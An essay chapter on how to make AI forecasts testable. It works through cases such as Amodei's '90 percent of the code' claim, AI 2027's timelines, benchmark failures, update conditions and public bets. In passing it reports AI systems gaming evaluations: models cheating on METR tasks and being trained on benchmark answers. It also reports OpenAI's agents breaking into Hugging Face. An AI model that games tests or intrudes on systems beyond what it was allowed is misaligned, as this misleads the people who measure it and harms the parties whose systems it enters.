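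### Rewriting a vague claim

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep-learning methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He didn't say how to test this, so whoever graded it later had to choose a test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a reasonable basis for judging his advice, but it doesn't settle his prediction, because hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software beat all of them at reading scans.

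To repair the forecast, start with the event. Radiologists do many things, so Hinton would have had to pick one, such as finding lung cancer on chest scans. "Better" needs a threshold, since it could mean better than the average radiologist or better than the best, and it could mean missing fewer cancers or raising fewer false alarms. Total errors, compared with the average of 20 radiologists, would do. "Within five years" becomes 31 December 2021. "Completely obvious", his phrase, suggests a probability of at least 95%, and if he would have balked at betting 19 to 1, he should have chosen a lower number. For a source he could name two medical journals, and for a fallback he could say what happens if studies conflict or nobody runs one. The result might read:

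> There is a 95% chance that by 31 December 2021 *Radiology* or *The Lancet* will publish a study in which a deep-learning system looking for lung cancer on chest scans makes fewer errors than the average of at least 20 radiologists reading the same scans. If studies disagree, the largest one counts. If there is no such study, the forecast is false. If both journals close, a radiologist whom both sides accept will decide.

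This version is much duller than the original and covers only a small part of what Hinton meant. If he also expected hospitals to employ fewer radiologists, he could have published that as a separate forecast, to be settled by an official headcount. Readers could then have seen which part of his view was wrong.

### When the measure breaks before the date

Benchmarks are appealing sources for settling a forecast because they produce a number that nobody has to interpret, but the people who run them revise and abandon them, and companies change what they report. The AI Digest survey lost a question this way when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks. In 2026, four of the best-known measures of AI progress caused similar problems, each for a different reason.

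In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, for reasons The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct fixes. Leading models had also been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Since about 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty, a model that had not been trained on the answers might not be able to score much above 84%, and a forecast of 90% was partly a forecast that models would be trained on them.

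A forecaster could have protected herself with a clause such as "If Epoch AI rates the benchmark as flawed before the date, the best score published before then counts." Naming the judge is important because Epoch AI didn't give the benchmark that rating until September. If a forecast was due in June and its clause mentioned only "a discredited benchmark", two people could have disagreed about whether the clause applied. They could instead agree to cancel the question if the benchmark is discredited, but then whoever is losing has a reason to hope that happens.

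In June 2026 Epoch AI reissued the FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, as it reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4, the hardest section, now has 43 problems instead of 50, so a forecast about "the best score on Tier 4" could be settled using either version. The forecaster should say that a corrected version replaces the old one, because she means to predict mathematical skill, not agreement with a faulty answer key. She should also say how to round scores. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which OpenAI gives as 98%, so a forecast of "at least 98%" would be true using the rounded score and false using the unrounded one.

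Astra also received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both. They differed because of the *harness*, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and manages what it remembers. The lower score used a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, and the higher one used memory features that OpenAI had designed. People who disagreed about whether Astra would reach 90% could therefore all have claimed to be right. A forecaster may not know which harnesses will exist when the forecast is settled, but she can still specify "the set-up that the organiser uses to compare different companies' models".

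In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. It warned that the figures weren't robust. A forecaster can specify that cheating counts as failure and that, if METR publishes several figures, the lowest one counts. If she predicts fast progress, this rule works against her, so opponents can't dispute a win by pointing to a lower figure.

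Time horizons have other ambiguities, which Eli Lifland discussed on AXRP with its host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time. Lifland thinks METR has no exact rule for how much computing an AI may use on a task, so the AI Futures Project's definition counts a success only if the AI is at least as efficient as a person. Filan pointed out that some of the human times are estimates and the measured ones come only from people who finished. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and takes an hour. An AI that succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time would have a 50% time horizon of less than an hour, even though it does better than almost everyone. A forecaster can't remove these ambiguities, but she can forecast "the figure METR publishes" rather than "the length of task that AI can do".

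Nobody could have foreseen all of these problems, so a sensible last clause names someone both sides trust to decide, within a month, any case the criteria don't cover. Because criteria this long are hard to read, a one-sentence version at the top also helps people like the minister.

### "90 percent of the code"

Asked about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

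He gave a threshold of 90% and a window that closed around 10 September 2025. He didn't give a probability, although earlier that evening he had given one, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", for the much vaguer claim that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within about two to four years. He didn't name a source either. The biggest gap was in how he defined the event, because he never said whose code he meant.

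The Information, a technology news site, took him to mean all code and asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F. The AI safety group Redwood Research chose a kinder reading and considered only code written at Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the answer is still probably no. Much depends on what one counts:

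| What "the code" could mean | AI's estimated share in autumn 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All code | About 40% | Claude, for The Information |
| All code that reaches finished products | 20–25% | Claude, for The Information |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |

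None of these numbers is solid. Claude drew on industry surveys, and Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

Amodei publicly judged his own prediction twice. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that includes both a miss and a hit. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the first answer. Redwood blames Amodei more than the journalists for this, and it worries more about his failure to admit the miss than about the miss itself. That seems right, since a forecaster who writes no criteria and then grades himself gains very little credibility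 by saying he was correct.

Redwood Research also wrote the rule that Amodei had left out. It counts code merged in the course of work that employees do or might otherwise have done, even if nobody would have bothered to write it without AI. It excludes code that models produce during their own training, data generated to train them, and probably scripts that nobody merges. The rule is sensible, but it came seven months after the forecast it was needed for. Redwood guesses that Amodei's wording implied about a 65% chance of success within six months. It estimates that a clear miss would have favored its own forecast over his by a likelihood ratio of a little above 2, which should have reduced trust in him only modestly.

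*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI now wrote 100% of his code. But that figure covers only one engineer, who runs the product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more useful figure, that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. Anthropic would presumably have said "more than 90%" if it could, so the prediction was probably still unfulfilled eight months after the window closed. Redwood had expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after the original remark, which may also have been slightly too soon.

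However, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. People who took Amodei to mean that AI would soon write most of his company's code were well prepared for 2026, but people who remembered only the deadline had an excuse to ignore him. A better wording would have been: "There's a 65% chance that AI will write at least 90% of the lines we merge at Anthropic this August. We'll publish the figure by October, and if we don't, count me as wrong."

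Even a clear result would have been weak evidence of how fast AI is changing programming. Redwood thinks that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Four days before Amodei's talk, Anthropic had made a larger forecast in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). But in a summary of the submission on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Most readers would take "we expect" to mean a probability above 50%. "Could emerge as soon as" is compatible with almost any probability, and no outcome would clearly refute it. Anthropic also wrote flatly in the submission that powerful AI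 "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029, so a reader could take three different deadlines from the submission and its summary.

Anthropic defined the event better than most. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital tool that an office worker has, work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. But Anthropic gave no test for any of these abilities. In November 2026, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof holds up, Anthropic's supporters can say that Claude has already reached the Nobel standard in mathematics, and sceptics can question whether it has done so in other disciplines.

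Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is the most careful attempt to make Anthropic's forecast testable. On Redwood's reading, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all the scientific work that most companies and laboratories could do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast was false. Redwood expects Anthropic's staff to find the AI research part fairly easy to judge. Outsiders may have to wait, because a company can keep its best system private.

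Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood's own estimate, in late 2025, was 6%. With those numbers, the result would favour Redwood by less than two to one (94 to 50) if the forecast failed, and Anthropic by more than eight to one if it came true. Anthropic therefore has much more to gain than to lose from a clear test, if it believes its forecast.

Redwood also compressed the story of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time to work out what Anthropic should expect to see on the way. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day. By September it would usually succeed at tasks that take many months and make research engineers five times as fast, and by December it would do virtually all their work. Anthropic never endorsed this timetable, so nobody can hold the company to it. If Anthropic had published its own, outsiders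 could have judged by the middle of 2026 whether its forecast was on course.

Amodei's wording became looser. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. This fairly describes an uncertain belief, but the date predicted by "years away" moves later each time someone repeats the phrase, so a critic who wants to check the forecast has to work out which repetition counts.

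### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were far more careful with numbers than Amodei, but many people know their forecast mainly by its title, which gives Kokotajlo's mode rather than the authors' later medians. A mode can easily come before a median when someone plans a project step by step. A builder who adds up the steps for a house might get eight months but promise it in ten, because something usually goes wrong and she can't say what. *AI 2027* is like the builder's eight-month sum, while the authors' medians also allowed for delays they couldn't name.

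Lifland explained on AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The authors also wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than the team's average, and the others found 2027 plausible enough to go along with it. Another argument for the title is that people who see a substantial chance of disaster within two or three years should warn others, even if they think it will probably take longer. One co-author has defended the choice by arguing that a forecaster can fairly use a most likely year if it isn't at the extremes of their range and they are open about it.

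The AI Futures Project wasn't open enough about the difference between its modal and median forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project complains that newspapers exaggerated its change of mind by comparing its old mode with its new median, but admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining the difference to the scenario's foreword in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, but people who mention the scenario usually repeat its title without the note.

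Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" made people focus on dates more than the team had anticipated. He thinks this was good overall, because many readers came to believe that AI could advance very quickly. But a title without a year would have brought most of that benefit, and the team will lose credibility in 2028 if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for giving a range in his essay *Broad Timelines* (2026). He uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI that can equal or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that no single year can sum up a forecast like that. Specialists may read a named year as a median, but he thinks most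 people read it as a deadline, after which they can start complaining. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, and he fears that people will then dismiss everyone who warned about AI.

Ord is right that a range is more honest, but it is much harder to check. If Kokotajlo published only his 80% range, nobody could show that his forecast was too early until after 2050, which would not help the minister. Many listeners would also find "somewhere between next year and the middle of the century" useless.

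Ord's essay contains a better format, although he offers it for planning, not for keeping score. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. People who know nothing about medians can understand this, and they can check the first number in January 2029 if both sides have agreed on a test for the event. Suppose a sceptic gives the current term 2%. If such AI arrives during that term, Kokotajlo's forecast beats the sceptic's by 14 to 1, and if it doesn't, the sceptic's beats his by less than 1.4 to 1.

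## Saying in advance what would change your mind

Nobody can score Kokotajlo's 28% against the sceptic's 2% until January 2029, and both forecasters will probably change their numbers before then. Listeners will trust those changes more readily if they know beforehand what would cause them. An *update condition* is an observation that a forecaster names in advance, together with the change of view it would cause. "I'll worry less if progress slows" doesn't qualify, because it leaves open what counts as slowing and how much less the speaker would worry.

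Unless a forecaster says in advance what would change her mind, she can fit almost any outcome to her view. Suppose she expects AGI by 2030. If next year's models are impressive, she can say she saw it coming, and if they are disappointing, she can say the companies are keeping their best systems private. She may be sincere both times. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard many such explanations from political experts whose predictions he had scored. The economist Jason Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they often called a failed prediction a near miss, though almost none of them made the same allowance for other people. Some said they had made the right mistake because it is better to be safe than sorry, an excuse that will tempt anyone who warns about disasters.

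AI forecasters face the same temptation. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted in *AI 2027* that the public would pay more attention to AI, but the survey they chose to measure this showed no change. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their August revision, they called this their biggest error but wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter objected that the authors mostly notice people already interested in AI, and pointed out how little the public had reacted when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. One of the authors agreed that someone who knew nothing else should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. He also suggested that they could have left public opinion out of their tracking, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a sensible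 reason, but it would have been more convincing if he had given it before the survey results came in.

A forecaster who revises honestly looks just like someone backing away from a failed prediction. But if she said two years ago that a certain result would lower her forecast to 18%, and she now lowers it to 18% because of that result, critics can still say that she started too high, but not that she is making excuses.

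### How far to move

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AGI by the end of 2030. Her milestone for the end of 2028 is that an outside auditor has confirmed that an AI company trained a new leading model without any employee writing code or choosing experiments. She gives this a 70% chance if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 10% chance if it isn't.

| | Futures with AGI by 2030 | Futures without it | Her new forecast |
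|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone happens | 28 | 6 | 28/34 = 82% |
| Milestone doesn't happen | 12 | 54 | 12/66 = 18% |

She therefore expects to end up at 82% in 34 futures and at 18% in 66. The weighted average, 0.34 × 82% + 0.66 × 18%, is 40%, her starting estimate. The two must match because the 28 futures in the first row and the 12 in the second are the 40 she began with.

A forecaster who expects the evidence to move her forecast in only one direction has made an error. If she is sure that next year's news will raise her forecast, she already has a reason to raise it today. She can think a fall is more likely than a rise, but then the possible rise has to be larger. Here a fall is about twice as likely, and her forecast would fall by 22 points or rise by 42. If she publishes only the observations that would make her more worried, readers should ask what would make her less worried.

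Kokotajlo came close to this error at the end of 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he wrote that he had private information pointing towards somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to revise his forecast in one to three months and expected the new dates to be earlier. He may already have allowed for some of this information, but if he could predict the revision, he should arguably have made it at once.

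The rule holds for the probability of an event by a fixed date. A median arrival date can move in a predictable direction even if the forecaster has made no error. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, as long as it hasn't arrived, has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median is always about five years away, so she moves it a year later after each year without AGI. She could have predicted this at the start, but newspapers could report a new delay each time. Meanwhile, her probability of AGI by the original median date falls from 50% to 43% after the first year. She should publish that probability too, because the change shows that she is learning something.

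People usually change their minds too little. Tetlock compared how far experts moved their probabilities after a surprise with how far the arithmetic implied they should. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that "foxes", who drew on many ideas, moved about 59% as far as they should have. "Hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea, moved about 19% as far, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. On seeing the milestone, a forecaster at 40% would go to 65% if they updated like a typical fox, but only to 48% if they updated like a typical hedgehog.

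A sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance can use the same milestone. If he accepts the forecaster's view that the milestone has a 70% chance of occurring if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance if it doesn't, seeing it should raise his estimate to 27%. But he may think that AI could easily automate its own research and still fall short of AGI, and so put the second figure at 60%. In that case, seeing the milestone should raise his estimate only to 6%. The two should settle this disagreement before 2028, because afterwards one of them will have a reason to change the numbers.

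### What moved the AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full history of revisions to its forecasts, which concern several different milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group uses *AGI* to mean much stronger AI, at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In April 2025 the group mainly forecast the *superhuman coder*, which is somewhat stronger than an automated coder.

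| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | His median for AGI | What moved him |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to January 2025 | – | 2027 | (It had been 2029 before he joined OpenAI) |
| February 2025 | – | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
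| November 2025 | – | About 2030 | Events running slower than *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | The group's new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI programming |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | By early 2029 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue |

The 2025 delays are small compared with his earlier changes. The AI Futures Project worked out from an old forecast that his median in 2018 was around 2070, and by November 2020 it was 2030. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by the end of that year. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks. But he no longer remembers why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, which is a good argument for recording the reason at the time.

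The forecast from the model behind the January 2026 dates moved mostly because the authors corrected the model. With Lifland's estimates, its date for a superhuman coder went from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. The old model had a bug and unintentionally assumed that improvements to AI software would not get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did the need for computing power to run experiments. The last year came from changes to other estimates, and just over half of it reflected slower progress than expected on METR's 80% time horizon.

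Forecasters can't list mistakes they haven't found, but they can allow for them in their forecasts. In April 2025 the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland put his median at 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about. He now thinks 2030 looks more right.

Along with the new model, Kokotajlo published a list of developments that would change his forecast. If benchmark trends kept up their pace, he would move towards shorter timelines, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely. He would count AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and revenue doubling or less as evidence for longer ones. He also wanted reliable measurements of *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. Once these showed a trend, he would refit the model to it and perhaps rebuild the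 model around it.

He has largely kept to the list. Three months later, the group published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Because METR's newer figures and three new AI models had shown the fast trend continuing, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both moved their automated-coder dates about a year and a half earlier. The revenue condition isn't due until the end of the year, but growth is on course to pass the upper mark. Four times the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2025 would be about $122 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached most of that by July.

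In August the authors began using coding uplift and revenue alongside time horizons, giving uplift the most weight. The uplift data were still much weaker than Kokotajlo had hoped. A METR study suggested that programmers work 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. The other two methods gave similar dates. The authors found this encouraging, but they admitted they might have chosen their estimates with the answer they expected in mind.

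The main weakness of Kokotajlo's list is that it gives the direction of each change but not the size. Nobody could tell from it whether a fourfold rise in revenue would move his forecast by a month or by two years, and it doesn't cover a threefold rise at all. He could also change his forecast for reasons that weren't on the list. He did so in April partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which led him to reduce the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Yet when a reader asked in August about OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, one of the authors said it had made no difference because they already expected a stronger model every few months. That is the right way to treat a model that fits the expected trend, but outsiders can't tell what made Opus 4.6 different.

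The authors also changed what they were forecasting. In August they announced that their dates assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them had been assuming this all along, but they hadn't made it clear. Such a forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down but, like Kokotajlo's 70% for catastrophe, it can't be checked if a government does step in. The authors would do well to also publish a forecast of what they actually expect to happen.

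Kokotajlo and Lifland haven't agreed on a test that would settle their differences. In April, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028 and Lifland in mid-2030. Lifland wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that most of the gap comes from the time horizon each thinks is necessary, at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo says one year and Lifland says 125 years, partly because they count the hours differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Better measurements of today's models won't resolve that disagreement. When a reader asked in August which milestones would, the forecasters named none. One called the situation "somewhat concerning", and another said it was causing him angst.

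The milestone is part of the difficulty because it depends on a choice no company will ever have to make, between its engineers and its AI. One reader warned that even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. An author agreed but said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. Another reader proposed watching for the point when a company's spending on AI reaches a set fraction of its payroll. This test is cruder, but a company could settle it by publishing both figures.

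### The headlines of January 2026

Soon after the new model came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is typical, and the Guardian ran a story with nearly the same headline. The Examiner reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

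The 2027 in this comparison was the old mode, while the new dates came from a model set to median estimates, so a reader would think the forecast had slipped by four years or more. Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The Guardian and others also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's estimates by default, and Lifland expects slower progress. Some papers implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, but the Irish Examiner called it a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo on the team's longer timelines.

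On 27 January the authors answered with a post listing their old and new modes and medians for each milestone, and switched the website to Kokotajlo's estimates. The AI Futures Project wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake. A commenter advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors.

The authors were right about the numbers, but the forecast had moved later, as the newspapers said. Kokotajlo published his list of conditions on the same day as the new dates, which was too late to help. If *AI 2027* had included a sentence such as "if the trend in time horizons slows to this rate by December, we'll move our median to 2030", reporters could have checked whether the authors were doing what they had promised. Some would have written the same headline anyway. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that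 summarised Tetlock's book, notes that the media tend to prefer decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes, and the hedgehogs changed their minds least.

### Conditions from graders, modellers and sceptics

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the American government would end up running a project to build it. Edison (2026) graded eight of the essay's predictions in a scorecard named after it, *Situational Awareness*, and listed what would change the grades.

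| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Edison's verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025–26 | On track | At the end of 2026, AI still can't do most entry-level office tasks without a person cleaning up |
| Computing power and efficiency keep growing on trend | On track | The next generation of models lands more than ten times below trend, or a major company gives up on scaling |
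| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, exceeded | None given |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong | They fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations, or they turn out to depend on copying closed models and companies find a lasting way to block this |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | By 1 January 2028, no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering |
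| A formal US government AGI project by 2027–28 | Open | None given |
| Intelligence explosion, 2027–29 | Too early | None given |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage, 2030s | Too early | None given |

Edison promised to say what would change each verdict but did so for only four. The condition on open-source models is the best because it includes a number and affects an important recommendation. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their models like state secrets, which makes less sense if anyone can download something almost as good a few months later. The condition on AGI is the weakest because "meaningful" is still undefined. Edison admits this and asks readers to help define it before the deadline.

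Edison also declined to give Aschenbrenner credit for revenue, because the companies were well short of the $100 billion a year he had sketched. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure the following month. Whether this should change Edison's judgement depends on whether their revenues should be combined, and no condition stated in advance settles that.

The scorecard is modest work that Edison researched and drafted with a lot of help from Claude. Its conditions commit only Edison, since Aschenbrenner never agreed to them and can reject any verdict without breaking his word. But they improved at least one argument. When a commenter, Nick Laing, objected that open-source models were still far behind, Edison conceded that the miss was not as clear as the scorecard had suggested and asked him how large the gap would have to be, a question critics should be asked more often.

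Some well-known forecasters have hardly changed their predictions. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. These dates look much better now than they did then. However, each year without such AI should have lowered Legg's 50% a little, unless other evidence offset this. Neither seems to have said what would have changed his mind, so it is hard to know how much of their consistency was good judgement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then in 1999 moved his date to 2040, which at least shows that he was willing to revise it.

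Publishing a model tells readers much of what would change the forecast, because anyone can put in new data and see the result. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with the newer figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Readers still need to watch for changes that a model's author makes by hand, like the one Kokotajlo made after seeing Opus 4.6.

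In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics gave their clearest condition for changing their minds, a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. That question runs until 2030, so it is too soon to say whether they will keep their word. In newspapers, sceptics tend to be vaguer. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told reporters that AI would need many more practical skills for anything like *AI 2027* to happen. He could make this an update condition by naming three of those skills and saying how much he would change his view if AI had them by the end of 2027.

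### A template and a schedule

One reader of the April update warned that forecasters who try too hard to be precise may end up writing what is easy to specify instead of what they believe. Kokotajlo also expects to change his mind because of arguments he hasn't thought of yet. So a forecaster should publish only a few conditions, choose those that would move her a long way, and leave room for other reasons. With the numbers from the worked example, one might read:

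> On 1 January 2027 I give a 40% chance to AGI by the end of 2030, as defined on this page. On 31 December 2028 I will check whether an outside auditor has confirmed that an AI company trained a new leading model without any employee writing code or choosing experiments. I give this a 70% chance if AGI is coming by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance if it isn't. I will raise my forecast to about 82% if it has happened and lower it to about 18% if it hasn't. If no company has allowed an audit, someone my critics and I both accept will decide from the public evidence. I will announce the result by 31 January 2029. If I announce a different number, I will say what else changed my forecast and by how much.

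Without the last sentence, she would have to either break her promise or ignore the two years of other news that will have arrived by then.

She also needs dates for announcing changes, or people will suspect her of waiting for a convenient moment. The AI Futures Project planned to update every quarter, but its second update of 2026 slipped to mid-August because of other work, and the AI Futures Project had published no further one by late November. A small team could more easily keep to something like this:

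- Every January and July, publish the same figures for the same milestones, with the previous ones beside them, even if nothing has changed.
- Within a month of a condition coming due, announce the outcome and the new forecast.
- If a probability changes by ten points or more between these dates, announce it within a week.
- After correcting a mistake in a model, show how far the correction moved the forecast and how far new evidence did.

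Each announcement should begin with a sentence a reporter can copy, such as "In January our median for AGI was December 2030, and it is now mid-2029." Few reporters on a deadline will look up the old median.

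## Making public bets

In a public bet, someone who disagrees with the forecaster has to accept the question first, and the loser has to pay. A forecaster who only publishes her probabilities and updates them on schedule writes her own questions and owes nothing when she gets one wrong.

One of the largest recent bets on AI took two days to arrange. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X on 14 August 2026, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with suggested terms. They and three others then settled the details, which appear in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen risk a combined $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US economic output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier.

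### What a bet adds to a probability

If MacAskill had only published a probability and been wrong, he would have lost a little credibility with anyone who remembered it. He now stands to lose $10,000 as well, which gives him a reason to check beforehand whether he believes his number. Nobody is holding the money, so the losers will pay only because they publicly promised to.

Bettors also check each other's wording for loopholes that could lose them the bet. Moll posted a clause that measures growth from the previous peak, so that an ordinary recovery from a deep recession can't count as an explosion. MacAskill posted one that counts only human beings in "per person", in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. When Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, he had no opponent to ask him whose code he meant.

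People outside the field also notice bets, though they would probably ignore a revised probability. In April 2023, The Guardian interviewed the economist Bryan Caplan because a chatbot was threatening his unbeaten betting record (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023).

### What the odds reveal

Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars will profit on average if the probability of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so his break-even probability is 10,000/50,000, or 20%. If the true chance of explosive growth is 30%, he gains an average of 0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000, or $5,000. If it is 10%, he loses an average of $5,000.

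The odds therefore give only a limit on what each side believes. MacAskill's bet suggests that he puts the chance above 20%, but he could believe 25% or 90%. Bettors should publish their probabilities alongside the stakes, because otherwise nobody can use the bet to measure their calibration.

A record of wins and losses also means little without the odds. Caplan (2016) lists a bet in which he risked $200 to win $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next American president, so he was presumably more than 99.5% sure of winning. Anyone who can find people to take the other side can build a perfect record from bets like that.

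### A gold medal in mathematics

The best-known bet between two people who worry about AI came out of a November 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the future of AI, and it involved no money. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through steady growth that people could see coming. Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI is likely to kill everyone, expected life to look fairly normal until things suddenly went wrong. They looked for a nearer event they disagreed about and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

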